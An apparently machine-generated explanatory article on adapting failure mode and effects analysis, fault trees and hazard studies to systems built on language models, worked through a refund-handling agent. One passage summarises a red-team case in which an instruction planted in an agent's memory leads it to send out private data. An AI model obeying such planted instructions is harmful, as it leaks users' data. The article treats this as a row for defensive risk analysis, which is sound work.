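# Failure mode and fault tree analysis of systems built on language models

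## How FMEA and fault trees work and what they assume

Engineers use failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) and fault tree analysis to work out how a system could fail while they can still change it. An FMEA is a worksheet on which a team lists the parts of the system and the ways each part can fail, then traces each failure forward to its effect on the whole system. A fault tree is a diagram that works in the opposite direction. The team puts one harmful event at the top and works backward to the failures that could cause it, alone or together. NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002) compares this backward method to the work of Sherlock Holmes, who starts from the evidence and reconstructs the events behind it.

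*Fault Tree Analysis*, Ruijters and Stoelinga's survey of more than 150 papers, reports that FMEA is used in defence, aviation, carmaking and railways, and that the US Department of Labor accepts fault trees in workplace risk assessments. Both methods developed around parts such as valves, relays and pumps, whose failures an experienced engineer can list and often count. Teams now want to use them on systems in which a central part is a language model, a program that takes in text and produces text, including commands that other programs carry out. A language model can output almost anything, so its possible failures are harder to list than the few ways a valve can fail. Whether the two methods still work for these systems depends on what each of their steps assumes.

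### Origins, and NASA's change of mind

FMEA is older than fault tree analysis. Kabir's *An overview of Fault Tree Analysis and its application* traces it to MIL-P-1629, a US military procedure that the Department of Defense later updated as MIL-STD-1629A. H. A. Watson of Bell Laboratories, with support from M. A. Mearns, devised fault trees in 1961 (1962 by Boeing's account) for the US Air Force's Minuteman missile. David Haasl, an engineer at Boeing, then applied the method to the whole missile. The Minuteman analysts drew only three trees, one for each event they most wanted to prevent, such as an accidental ignition of the motor.

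The arithmetic behind fault trees predates them. In *Reliability and Failure in NASA Missions*, Jones (2015) describes how Robert Lusser, an engineer on the German V-1 who later joined Wernher von Braun's rocket programme in Huntsville, showed that if a system needs all its parts to work, its reliability is the product of theirs. Such a system with a thousand parts that each work 99.9 percent of the time works only 37 percent of the time. Lusser did this kind of calculation for the Apollo programme, announced that the plan to reach the Moon would fail, and returned to Germany.

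NASA's own analysts put Apollo's chance of success at "less than 5 percent", according to Jones in *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis*. The agency's administrator feared that such numbers could do irreparable harm and stopped the analysis. NASA relied instead on FMEA and other methods that describe failures without calculating their probability. It returned to calculating probabilities only after the space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986.

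NASA had some reason to distrust the estimate, which was badly wrong. Six of the seven crews that set out to land on the Moon did so, and all seven came home. If the true success rate had been 5 percent, the chance of six successes in seven tries would have been about one in ten million. The forecast may have helped prevent the failures it predicted, since Jones credits the early awareness of danger for Apollo's cautious planning and painstaking design. But working without numbers also went badly. When the shuttle programme had to produce a risk figure because one payload carried plutonium, a study found that solid-fuel boosters had failed on about 1 launch in 40. NASA replaced that record with an "engineering judgment" of 1 in 1,000 or even 1 in 10,000. After the Challenger accident, the physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission that investigated it, found working engineers who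 put the chance of losing a shuttle near 1 in 100 and managers who put it near 1 in 100,000. The programme ultimately lost two shuttles in 135 flights.

Jones blames the Challenger disaster on the decision to drop risk analysis, because it let designers accept a vehicle with no means of escape for the crew. This is hard to establish, since NASA had a booster failure rate and overrode it. The episode shows that a probability can mislead by being too high or too low, and that a list of failures without probabilities lets an organisation believe what it likes about the total risk.

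### An example: the refund system

Suppose an online shop automates its refunds. A language model reads a customer's message and either proposes a refund or declines. A fixed rule, written in ordinary code, rejects any refund above the order's value. A second language model reviews the proposal, and if it approves, a payment tool sends the money. *FAMA* (2026) tests language models on similar work, using retail and airline tasks that require them to call software tools.

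Each of the two language models is a *model component*, a part of the larger system as a pump is part of a cooling circuit. The ordinary software around them is the *harness*. It assembles the prompt (the instructions, the refund policy, the customer's message and the order record), passes it to the model, and converts the reply into a form a program can use. It also controls which tools the model can use and what information it receives from earlier steps. Engineers call a system an *agent* when the model's output determines what the system does next, such as which tool to call, what to look up or when to stop. The refund system is an agent with little freedom, since the harness fixes the order of the steps and the model only fills in the decisions.

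The same prompt can produce different replies because a language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, with some randomness in each choice. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws one in proportion to those probabilities. If "approve" has a probability of 0.97 at the decisive step and "decline" has 0.03, the system will decline the same message about three times in a hundred. An early draw also affects the rest of the reply, because the model uses the text so far as input when computing the next probabilities.

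Operators can turn off random sampling and always take the most likely token, but the output can still vary. Servers process many customers' requests together, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the chips add up long sums. The resulting small rounding differences can change which of two nearly tied tokens is chosen. A provider may also replace the model without changing its name. The largest source of variation, however, is that customers write different messages.

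### One row of an FMEA

The central term in an FMEA is the *failure mode*, the observable way in which a part fails to do its job. The cause is why the part failed, and the effect is what the failure does to everything downstream. The same event can be any of the three, depending on which part the team is analyzing. Stamatelatos and colleagues give the example of a valve that cannot open, which is a failure mode for the valve's designer, an effect for whoever builds the actuator that moves the valve, and a cause for whoever is responsible for the whole fuel line.

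Here is one row of the worksheet for the refund system, with each column written on its own line. The scores are illustrative.

| Column | What the team enters | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Part | The component under study | First model |
| Failure mode | How it visibly fails | Proposes a refund that the shop's policy does not allow |
| Cause | Why it fails that way | The customer reports a missing parcel, and the prompt lacks the delivery record |
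| Effect | What follows for the system | If the second model approves, the shop pays money it does not owe |
| Severity | How bad the effect is, from 1 to 10 | 5 |
| Occurrence | How often the failure happens, from 1 to 10 | 6 |
| Detection | How likely current checks are to miss it, from 1 to 10 | 4 |
| Action | What the team will change | Add the delivery record to the prompt |

The detection score confuses newcomers because a higher score means worse detection, with 10 meaning that the checks will almost certainly miss the failure. A higher number is therefore worse in all three columns, and the team can multiply them to get the *risk priority number*, which ranges from 1 to 1,000 and here is 5 × 6 × 4 = 120. A second row might cover a payment tool that sends the same refund twice. This failure is equally severe, but rarer and harder to notice, so the team scores it 5 × 2 × 8 = 80 and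 deals with it later. After adding the delivery record to the prompt, the team scores the first row again. If occurrence falls from 6 to 3, the row's risk priority number falls to 60 and the duplicate refund moves to the top of the list.

The scores are ratings that people agree on in discussion, and their product is used only to rank the rows. An FMEA can also use actual probabilities. The NASA handbook gives the example of two amplifiers wired in parallel, each with a failure probability of 0.001. In past experience with that type of amplifier, 90 percent of failures were open circuits, which do no harm because the other amplifier keeps working. Another 5 percent were short circuits, which bring down the system. The remaining 5 percent were spread over 28 rarer modes whose effects nobody has traced, so the analysts cautiously assume that all of them bring down the system. Each amplifier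 then contributes 0.00005 from short circuits and 0.00005 from the rarer modes, so the probability that a single amplifier failure brings down the system is 0.0002. If the analysts had assumed that every amplifier failure does so, the figure would have been 0.002, ten times higher.

The analysts don't need to understand the 28 leftovers because they know from past amplifier failures how large the remainder is. Someone filling in the same sheet for a language model can easily write "other" in the mode column, but would find it much harder to put a percentage beside it.

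FMEA considers failures one at a time, and more data cannot remove this limit. The effect in the refund row contains an "if", but the worksheet has no place to record how often the second model's error coincides with the first's. Stamatelatos and colleagues also warn against mistaking form for substance, since a team can fill in every cell without having analysed anything.

### Building a fault tree

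A fault tree starts with its *top event*, the harmful event whose causes the team wants to find. For the shop, the top event is that the system pays a refund the shop does not owe. The team has to define this event precisely, because the tree's logic treats an event as either happening or not happening. For example, the team has to decide before drawing the tree whether the event includes paying 30 dollars when the policy grants 20. Analysts usually find it easier to agree on what counts as failure than on what counts as success. They may disagree about whether an aircraft that flies slower than promised is a success, but they will agree that a crash is a failure.

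The team works down from the top event in the smallest steps it can, identifying the *immediate* causes at each step. In the handbook's example, a tap gives no water, and the immediate causes are that the tap is blocked or that no water is reaching it. Someone who jumps straight to a burst main in the street overlooks the ways every valve in between can fail.

For the refund, the immediate causes are that the payment tool sends money nobody approved, or that it correctly carries out a wrong approval. Either is enough, so an *OR gate* joins them to the top event. A wrong approval happens only if the first model proposes a refund the shop does not owe and the second model lets the proposal through, so an *AND gate* joins those two failures. The team stops at *basic events*, which are failures it does not intend to break down further, and assigns each one a probability.

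```
The system pays a refund the shop does not owe       [OR]
 |
 |-- Both models accept a wrong refund               [AND]
 |     |-- A: first model misjudges the request      0.004
 |     |-- B: second model misjudges the request     0.004
 |
 |-- C: payment tool fault                           0.000001
```

The fixed rule does not appear in the tree because it blocks a proposal only when the amount exceeds the order's value. A customer who falsely reports that a 40-dollar lamp arrived broken asks for 40 dollars, so the rule would not block the refund. An excessive refund would go out only if both models erred and the rule also failed. The handbook's ground rules let analysts leave such branches undeveloped when combinations of fewer failures lead to the same event and the inputs share no hardware. Even if the rule failed on one request in 10,000, the branch would add at most 0.0000000016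 to the total probability, assuming the three failures are independent.

The analyst can now find the tree's *minimal cut sets*. A cut set is any combination of basic events that together cause the top event, and it is minimal if removing any one of them leaves a combination that no longer does. Analysts often find these sets with an algorithm named MOCUS, which rewrites the tree as a table. It starts with the top event in a single cell and replaces each gate with its inputs, putting an OR gate's inputs in separate rows and an AND gate's inputs side by side in the same row. When only basic events remain, it removes repeats and any row that contains all the events of another. The refund tree takes two replacements and leaves the rows {A, B} and {C}. The combination {A, B, C} would also cause a wrong payment, but it is not minimal because it contains the other two sets.

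Cut sets are useful even without numbers, because a cut set with one member is a single failure that is enough to make the whole system fail. In this example, that failure is in the payment tool.

### Putting numbers in

Two formulas carry probabilities up the tree. For an AND gate:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

If A and B are independent, meaning that the occurrence of one leaves the probability of the other unchanged, then P(B given A) is simply P(B), and the formula becomes P(A) × P(B). For an OR gate:

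P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

The subtracted term keeps the formula from counting twice the cases where both events happen. If the events are independent, the right-hand side equals 1 − (1 − P(A)) × (1 − P(B)). When the probabilities are small, the subtracted term hardly matters, and most software just adds up the probabilities of the minimal cut sets. Stamatelatos and colleagues put the error of this shortcut within about 10 percent if the basic events have probabilities below 0.1. Jahanian (2025), in *Basic Computations in Fault Tree Analysis*, shows that the sum never underestimates the true probability, which suits safety work.

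For the refund system, suppose each model misjudges 4 requests in 1,000 by treating a refund as due when it is not, and the payment tool has a fault on one request in a million. These are invented figures, chosen to make the sums easy. Under independence:

- P(A and B) = 0.004 × 0.004 = 0.000016
- P(top event) = 0.000016 + 0.000001 = 0.000017

That is 17 wrong refunds per million requests; the exact formula gives 0.000016999984. The two models together account for 16 of the 17, and the payment tool accounts for 1. The cut sets alone made the tool look like the greater risk, because it is the only part that can cause the top event by itself. Making the tool perfect would lower the total only to 16 per million, while removing the second model would raise it to 4,001.

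A few cut sets usually account for most of the total. In Jahanian's example of a safety shutdown system with seven minimal cut sets, one pair of valves accounts for about 95 percent of it. People use fault trees largely to find the few failures worth spending money on. The ranking of cut sets is often more trustworthy than the total, though both rely on the same inputs.

The NASA handbook calls it bad practice to build a fault tree by joining the rows of a finished FMEA, because the rows don't record how failures combine. The FMEA is better used to check the tree. If a serious failure mode in the FMEA leads to the top event but doesn't appear in the tree, the tree is missing a branch.

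### What the arithmetic takes for granted

The figure of 0.000017 covers only the failures that someone thought to include in the tree. Stamatelatos and colleagues say that a tree contains the faults its analyst judges realistic, and they regard totals of one in a billion or below as fictitious, a sign that the analyst has missed a more likely route to the top event. Both methods therefore assume that somebody can write a complete or nearly complete list of failure modes. For hardware, much of that list can come from experience. *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* (2025) describes a project that extracted recurring failures such as seal damage from 1,312 maintenance records of blowout preventers, the devices that seal an oil well in an emergency. Such records help because seals on the next blowout preventer will probably fail in much the same ways.

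The handbook covers one component with open-ended behaviour, the human operator. It advises analysts to model the operator's failure to take a required step but to leave out errors of commission, in which a person does something unforeseen, because the range of possible actions is almost unlimited. A language model looks much more like the operator than like the valve. Following the same advice for the first model in the refund system would mean ignoring the wrong proposals it makes up itself, which are most of what the shop is worried about. Instead of listing broken parts, some safety engineers use System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to find unsafe control actions.

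A fault tree also requires *a fixed structure*. It depicts one configuration at one moment, and Kabir points out that standard trees cannot capture systems whose behaviour depends on their mode or on the order in which things fail. Dynamic fault trees extend the method to some of these cases, including spare parts and failure sequences. The refund system easily meets the requirement because its harness runs the same steps every time. An agent that chooses its own tools, or retries after a refusal, in effect needs a new tree for each request.

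Fault tree calculations also usually assume *constant probabilities*. Hardware analysts usually start from a failure rate λ, the number of failures per hour of use, and compute the chance of a failure within t hours as 1 − e^(−λt), which is close to λt when the result is small. A pump that fails once per million hours has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing during a thousand hours of use. Because the usual calculation holds λ constant, it suits random failures, which occur by chance at a measurable rate, better than systematic ones, which follow from the design and recur whenever their triggering conditions do. For events with no hourly rate, such as human errors, analysts enter a fixed probability per act. The 0.004 in the refund tree is one of these. Using it for next month assumes that customers will ask roughly what they asked last month and that the same model will answer them. Analysts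 can still use a rate they are uncertain about. The National Academies, for example, recommended that NASA express its estimate for the loss of a vehicle as a curve across possible frequencies, with a wider curve showing more uncertainty. But such a curve still describes a single underlying rate.

The refund tree's low failure estimate comes mostly from multiplying 0.004 by 0.004, which is valid only if the two models' errors are independent. Kabir notes that analysts usually assume independent basic events. Hardware engineers have long worried about common-cause failure, in which several parts fail together for a shared reason, and two language models reading the same customer's message could fail together for many reasons. If the second model approved every mistake the first one made, the shop would be back at 4,001 wrong refunds per million despite paying for the second model.

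## Naming the failure modes of a language model

An engineer can easily list the main failure modes of a valve: it sticks open, sticks closed or leaks. Whether an open valve is correct depends on the command, but there are only two commands, so the engineer can check every combination of command and position.

Unlike a valve, which has a short list of positions, the first model in the refund system produces text. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^250 possible 50-token replies. The model's input, the customer's message, corresponds to the valve's command and is also free text. There are too many combinations to check individually, so the team has to sort them into groups and give each group a row in the FMEA. It can find groups by studying past failures, by asking a fixed set of questions about each message, or by looking at what the harness does with each output. With any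 of these methods, the team also needs a strict definition of a failure mode, which the usual vocabulary of AI failures doesn't provide.

### What "hallucination" leaves unclear

A hallucination is a fluent statement that is false or unsupported by the model's input. Most published lists of model failures include it. Microsoft's 2025 taxonomy of agent failures does, and *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) lists it alongside shortcut learning, in which a model picks up a misleading pattern from its training data. In FMEA terms, shortcut learning is a cause, but hallucination is harder to classify.

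In *Failure Modes in LLM Systems*, Vinay (2025) describes hallucinations as fluent but false text. Vinay explains that models produce it because they maximize the likelihood of the wording rather than its truth, and that other tools then use the invented information without any error signal. The description works well enough, but it puts a failure mode, a cause and an effect under one name, so a team that writes "hallucination" in the mode column can't easily score the row or decide what to fix.

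In the missing parcel example from the earlier worksheet, the prompt lacks the delivery record, and the first model writes that the carrier lost the parcel and proposes a refund. The shop can observe that the model proposed a refund the shop doesn't owe. The invented loss is one cause of the proposal, and the missing record is the cause the shop can address. If the model had instead misread the 30-day return period, the harness would have received the same proposal, and adding the delivery record would not have helped. A model could also hallucinate a harmless detail in a reply to the customer, with no effect on payments.

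The word sometimes belongs in the mode column. As with the valve that Stamatelatos and colleagues describe, the right column depends on which part the team is analyzing. For a team that trains language models, a false statement is a failure mode, while for the shop it is a cause.

Researchers also disagree about what "failure mode" means. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, define it as "the specific mechanism through which a system can fail", which is closer to what an FMEA calls the cause. Anyone copying entries from a published list into an FMEA worksheet therefore has to check whether each one is a failure mode or a cause.

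Shah, Morovati and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI*, avoided the problem by labelling each fault separately by type, symptom and root cause. They sampled 385 faults from 13,602 bug reports and code changes in 40 open-source agent projects. For one fault, the type was a mistake in the language model's configuration, the symptom was errors in the exchange with the model, and the root cause was ambiguous settings. They identified 34 fault types, 12 categories of symptom and 12 of root cause. The most common root cause, at 28 percent, was a mismatch in data format between one component and the next. An FMEA team could use the symptoms to fill its mode column and the root causes to fill its cause column.

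Separate labels matter because the cause usually determines the repair. Li, Bahsoon and Chen (2026), in *Why Agentic Workflows Fail*, give the example of a tool call, which may fail because the model made up an argument, because the outside service is down, or because the service sent back a garbled response that the agent failed to check. They looked at 771 reported failures in which an agent was carrying out an action, and attributed 61 percent to something outside the agent. They then examined 50 of the 771 more closely and found a visible fix for 17. Programmers had fixed all ten of the outside problems outside the agent, and four of the seven agent problems inside it. Those are small numbers, but if the programmers had relied on a worksheet with a single row for "tool call fails", some of them would have looked for the fix in the wrong place.

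### When the same output is right and wrong

Suppose the first model proposes a refund of 40 dollars for a lamp. The proposal is correct if the lamp arrived broken and the policy covers breakage, but it is a failure if the customer is lying or the shop has already refunded the lamp. Nobody can tell which from the proposal alone. A failure mode for the model therefore has to describe how the output relates to the situation, as in "proposes a refund that the policy does not allow" rather than just "proposes 40 dollars".

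Pan and colleagues, who are reliability engineers, make this a general requirement. They say a claim that an AI system is reliable needs a definition of failure, a statement of the operating conditions (including the users, the kinds of input and the tools), and evidence, which stays valid only while those conditions hold. Their definition of failure includes a correct answer reached through invalid reasoning. By this definition, the first model fails if it approves a refund for a lamp that really did arrive broken but relies on a policy clause that doesn't exist, even though the shop owes the refund.

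A good argument for this is that the same invented clause could produce a wrong payment for the next customer. But somebody then has to read the reasoning as well as the result, and Pan and colleagues acknowledge that the reasoning a model writes down may not match the process that produced its answer. A shop that mainly cares about payments would probably do better to define the failure mode at the proposal and list unsound reasoning as a cause. Pan and colleagues also count it as a success when a system recognizes that it lacks support for an answer and declines or asks a person, so a refund model that never declines would do badly by their definition.

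### Coding failures that have already happened

Most published lists of failure modes come from reading *traces*, which are logs of what the agents wrote, which tools they called and what the tools returned. Researchers mark what went wrong in each trace and group similar problems together, revising the groups as they read more.

In 2025, Cemri and colleagues compiled the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), a list of failure modes for systems in which several language model agents work together. They ran seven popular multi-agent frameworks on more than 200 tasks, and six expert annotators helped analyze the results. MAST groups 14 failure modes into three categories: problems with the specification, misalignment between agents, and problems in verifying the work. The modes include repeating a step, losing the conversation history, failing to ask for clarification, and ignoring what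 another agent said. Researchers who build new taxonomies often compare them with MAST.

Cemri and colleagues refined the list through repeated tests of whether different annotators gave the same trace the same labels. They measured this with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Annotators using MAST reached a kappa of 0.88, which is high. Two people would get about the same score if they chose the same label in 90 percent of cases and would have matched in 20 percent by chance, since (0.9 − 0.2) / (1 − 0.2) is about 0.88. Cemri and colleagues also built a pipeline in which a language model applies the labels, so that people don't have to read every new trace.

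High agreement shows that people can learn to apply a list in the same way, but not that the list covers the failures of some other system. Li and colleagues found large gaps when they compared MAST with their own taxonomy of 65 failure types, which they built from 397 records in research papers and 1,196 in public bug reports and code changes on GitHub. All 14 MAST modes matched at least one of the 65 types, but 63 percent of the GitHub failures belonged to types with no MAST counterpart. When Li and colleagues read 50 failures individually, they judged that 39 didn't fit MAST, although the comparison of types had suggested 33, so the matching involves judgment.

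The two teams drew on different sources, so this is not a flaw in MAST, which makes finer distinctions than the longer list about how agents coordinate. Li and colleagues found that the source also mattered within their own data. Planning failures made up 8.1 percent of the records from papers and 0.7 percent of those from GitHub, while failures of outside tools and services made up 2.8 percent and 26.3 percent, respectively. Programmers can easily notice and report that a service has stopped responding, but they may never file a bug report about a poor plan. Neither set of percentages is an estimate of how often agents fail in each way.

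The failure modes also depend on the system's design. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) covers agents that each keep their own private context. Three MAST modes, including the loss of a shared conversation history, don't arise in these systems, but new ones do, such as one agent never discovering what another can do. *Efficient Failure Management for Multi-Agent Systems with Reasoning Trace Representation* (2026) sorts failed cases from three open-source systems into seven types. Only two of the types occurred in more than one system, and none occurred in all three. In SWE-Agent, which repairs software, 28 percent of the failures were errors in locating the code to change, a failure mode that would be useless in an FMEA of a system that handles refunds.

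Much of Microsoft's taxonomy, by contrast, comes from deliberate attacks. The company's AI Red Team, whose job is to attack Microsoft's own systems, catalogued the failures it had found in Microsoft's agents. It then revised the list with other internal groups and interviewed outside developers. The taxonomy separates security failures, such as a loss of confidentiality, from safety failures, which harm users or society. It also separates failures that are new with agents from those already seen in other AI systems, such as bias and hallucination.

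These categories describe effects and history, so an FMEA team would have to re-sort the entries by part and failure mode. The attacks are still useful because a trace of ordinary use may contain none. In Microsoft's worked example, an attacker plants a malicious instruction in an agent's memory, and the agent later recalls it and sends out private data. In a worksheet, the planted instruction is the cause, the unauthorized sending is the failure mode, and the leak is the effect. The refund system has no long-term memory, but a customer can put an instruction in a message, so the shop needs a similar row.

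Vinay's taxonomy, from November 2025, deals with whole applications and has 15 entries in three groups, covering failures of reasoning, of input and context, and of the surrounding system. It mixes causes, such as ambiguous prompts and lost context, with failure modes, such as a call to a tool that doesn't exist. It also includes a design decision, switching to a weaker model to save money, which could cause almost anything else on the list. Several labels, including "step repetition" and "conversation reset", come from MAST, so the overlap doesn't independently confirm either list. The most useful entry for the shop is output that is valid in form but breaks the rules of the business, such as a wrong refund.

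Smaller studies can add rows too. Roig (2025) read 900 traces from three models by hand for *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?* and found four recurring patterns. In one, the model can't find the thing it was asked about and substitutes something plausible. A refund model could do this when a customer mistypes an order number, a failure the shop might not have thought of. The shop can use all of these lists to check for rows it has missed, but it can't treat any of them as complete for its own system.

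People also agree less than MAST's kappa of 0.88 might suggest. In the pilot for their taxonomy, Li and colleagues got kappas of only about 0.3 to 0.4. After they refined the definitions, two independent annotators reached 0.61 to 0.79, depending on the label. Some disagreement may be unavoidable. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) presents a dataset with several expert opinions on each log, because experts can reasonably disagree about which step caused a failure. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) instead allows several labels for one failure, because its causes may interact.

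### Applying guide words to each message

In a *hazard and operability study* (HAZOP), engineers go through a design point by point and combine each quantity with guide words such as "no", "more", "less" and "reverse". "Temperature" with "more" gives a temperature that is too high, and the team discusses what could cause that and what would follow. *Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP–UML* (2016) notes that the method starts from possible deviations in the process instead of the failure modes of parts. Engineers can therefore use it on a component that nobody has seen fail.

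A version for computer systems, Software Hazard Analysis and Resolution in Design (SHARD), applies five guide words to the information passing between components: omission, commission, early, late and value. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) applied SHARD with STPA to a two-armed robot that holds patients in position during a breast X-ray. Many of the hazards found came from bad timing, premature actions or a misreading of the system's state, and involved no broken part.

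The guide words used for that robot are also easy to apply to a language model, because a tool call also passes information between components. Here they are applied to the refund proposal that the first model sends.

| Guide word | Deviation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | No proposal arrives when one is due | The lamp arrived broken and the model declines |
| Commission | A proposal arrives when none is called for | The customer only asked where the parcel was |
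| Early | The proposal arrives too soon | The policy requires the customer to return the lamp first |
| Late | The proposal arrives too late | The customer has already recovered the money through the bank |
| Value | The proposal contains wrong information | It names the wrong amount or the wrong order |

The two timing rows are the most useful addition. They cover a refund that was owed on Monday but no longer owed on Friday, a case that neither the worksheet nor the fault tree in the previous section included. An analyst who thinks of the model as answering questions correctly or incorrectly could easily miss it.

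The number of combinations grows quickly. The refund system has about five points where one component passes something to another, so applying five guide words to each gives about 25 combinations. Roig's agents had 29 tools each, which would give 145, without considering the order of the calls. *Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP–UML* warns of this combinatorial explosion and of how heavily the results depend on the analysts' skill.

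"Value" is the method's weak point for language models, because a text can be wrong in any number of ways, whereas a temperature can only be too high or too low. *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2022) combines guide words with attributes that experts choose for each function of the system. For a refund proposal, these might be the amount, the order, the recipient and the reason. The amount can only be too high or too low, and the order and recipient can only be the wrong ones. The reason is free text and can still be wrong in any number of ways, but it is a smaller problem than the whole proposal.

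### Sorting outputs at the harness boundary

The team can also look only at what the harness does with the reply and ignore the wording. Four yes-or-no questions are enough for the first model.

```
The first model replies, or its time runs out
 |
 Does the reply contain a call to propose a refund?
 |-- no:  NO CALL
 |-- yes: Can the harness read the call?
           |-- no:  MALFORMED CALL
           |-- yes: Does the fixed rule allow the amount?
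                     |-- no:  CALL REFUSED BY THE RULE
                     |-- yes: Does the shop owe this refund?
                               |-- yes: PERMITTED AND OWED
                               |-- no:  PERMITTED BUT NOT OWED
```

For the 40-dollar lamp, a polite apology with no proposal is "no call", and a proposal with no amount is malformed. The rule refuses a proposal for 400 dollars. A proposal for 40 dollars belongs in one of the last two classes, depending on whether the lamp was really broken.

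The list is more certain to be complete than most lists of hardware failure modes, because every question has only two answers and so every possible reply falls into exactly one of the five classes. The analyst can be sure of this without knowing anything about language models, and it would still be true if the provider replaced the model.

The team must draw the boundary carefully. A model may start generating and never finish, so the harness needs a time limit, after which it records "no call". That result is correct when the shop owes nothing but a failure when the customer is due a refund, so an analyst who cares about unfair refusals would ask the last question about "no call" results too and get six classes.

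Completeness also applies only to outputs that pass through the boundary. If the model writes to customers as well as proposing refunds, its messages can do damage even when it makes no call. Pan and colleagues cite *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which a chatbot gave a customer wrong information about bereavement fares. Sorting the chatbot's payment calls would not have revealed this error.

A larger problem is that ordinary code can answer only the first three questions. If the harness could determine whether a refund was owed, the shop wouldn't need the model. The shop therefore finds out which proposals were "permitted but not owed" from later checks and complaints, if at all.

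In the fault tree, this class is basic event A, the first model's misjudgment, with an invented probability of 0.004. The boundary analysis defines that event precisely but doesn't identify its causes. A proposal for 40 dollars that the shop doesn't owe could come from a customer's lie, a missing delivery record, a misread return period, an instruction hidden in the message or an order number that the model guessed. The harness receives the same call in every case, but each cause needs a different repair.

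The other classes can still be useful, especially with weaker models. *MASLab* (2025) reports a test of AgentVerse, a multi-agent system, running on Qwen-2.5-14B, a fairly small model. On a set of mathematics problems, 57 percent of the failures were format errors that left the system without a final answer, and the rest were wrong answers. A harness can detect a format error automatically and prompt the model again. As engineers fix the failures that the harness can detect, a growing share of the remaining failures will be valid calls with the wrong content.

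### A study that measured the classes

*Towards Agentic Agent-based Models* (Blando, Guerrazzi and colleagues, 2026) sorts a language model's tool calls in a similar way and counts the results. It uses Schelling's segregation model, a simulation in which agents from two groups live on a grid and move when too few of their neighbours belong to their own group. Normally a few lines of code count the similar neighbours, but here a language model does this for one of the agents. The language model reads a short statement from each neighbour, such as "Sky is beautiful", and calls one tool to count the neighbour as similar or another to count it as different. A neighbour who praises the sky should count as similar for an agent on the blue team but not for one on the red team.

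Before running the simulation, they tested four sizes of the Qwen3.5 model on four messages. Each model received each message in both roles, giving eight conditions per model, with three runs planned for each condition and random sampling turned off. They classed a run as correct if the model made the expected calls, erroneous if it chose the wrong tool or made the wrong number of calls, and stuck if it didn't finish in a usable way. The table counts conditions and lists the two kinds of error separately.

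| Model size (parameters) | Correct | Wrong tool | Wrong number of calls | Stuck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 billion | 5 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 4 billion | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 billion | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two smaller models failed in different ways. The 2-billion model handled most single messages but got stuck in both roles when it had to classify three neighbours at once. The smallest model finished that task in both roles but made two calls instead of three when it played the red team. A single failure rate for each model would not have shown this difference, which matters because the failures need different remedies. A time limit helps with a stuck model, and counting the calls would catch a missing call.

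For each combination of message and role, a model chose either the right tool in all three runs or the wrong tool in all three. The 2-billion-parameter model's score of 5 out of 8 is the share of hand-picked conditions it could handle, not the chance that its next call will fail. The score could have been different if Blando and colleagues had picked other messages. The models are small enough to run on a laptop, and the two larger ones made no errors.

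Blando and colleagues could identify the wrong-tool class because they wrote the messages and knew the right answers in advance. The shop can't automate this step. They also judged the three-neighbour task only by the totals, since the tools don't record which neighbour a call refers to. A model that misjudged two neighbours in opposite directions would have passed. That is reasonable for this simulation, because the agent's next move depends only on the totals, but the same output would be a failure in a system that used the individual answers.

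They then ran the full simulation with the 4-billion model in charge of one agent and found no significant difference in the share of agents satisfied with their neighbourhood. The test was very unlikely to detect one, because the grid holds about 320 agents. One agent's own satisfaction therefore changes the share by about 0.3 percentage points, while the confidence intervals could be as wide as 10 points. The clearest change was that the simulations took 8,917 seconds with the language model and about 2 without it. The categories "correct", "erroneous" and "stuck" cover every possible run, but a correct answer that takes seven seconds still counts as "correct", whereas an analyst using guide words would have asked whether answers could be late.

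### Complete or informative

The boundary classes are complete because the last one includes every failure the others leave out, but such a broad class gives the analyst little information. People made the coded lists by reading failures, which makes the lists informative but limits them to the failures those people saw.

The shop can combine the two by keeping the boundary classes and dividing "permitted but not owed" into smaller classes, using the coded lists and guide words for ideas. Suppose it checks its past payments and finds 200 wrong proposals. It might trace 90 to missing delivery records, 50 to a misread return period and 30 to false claims of damage, leaving 30 under "other". The list is still complete, and the shop now knows that "other" was 15 percent of the total, as the NASA analysts did for their rare amplifier modes. That share may change, because a new model version or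 a new kind of customer could bring failures the shop has not seen.

Dividing the class further leaves fewer cases in each row and makes it harder for people to agree on where a case belongs. The two annotators who checked the taxonomy by Li and colleagues agreed better on the three broad sources of failure than on the 65 detailed types, with kappas of 0.71 against 0.65 for the GitHub records and 0.79 against 0.72 for the papers. Li and colleagues separated similar-looking failures only when they differed in cause, remedy or the signal that reveals them. By that rule, the shop has no reason to separate false claims about lamps from false claims about chairs, but it should separate missing delivery records from misread return periods, because the first needs more data in the prompt and the second needs clearer instructions.

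## Scoring a model in an FMEA worksheet

After agreeing on the rows, the shop's team scores each one for severity, occurrence and detection. A pump's scores stay fairly stable because it does one job in one place and engineers have records of how often it fails, but a language model's scores can all change from one customer's message to the next. The team therefore has to decide which situation each score applies to.

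### Severity and the tools a model can use

The harm from a model's mistake depends on what the harness does with the output. In the refund system, a wrong proposal can cost the shop at most the value of the order, because the fixed rule rejects anything larger. If the shop later gives the first model a tool that changes the delivery address on an order, the model may misread messages as often as before, but a misreading can now send a laptop to a thief. The team therefore has to score severity separately for each tool, and score it again whenever the harness gains a tool, even if the model hasn't changed. The shop can also lower the severity without improving the model, for example by making refunds above 200 dollars wait for an employee.

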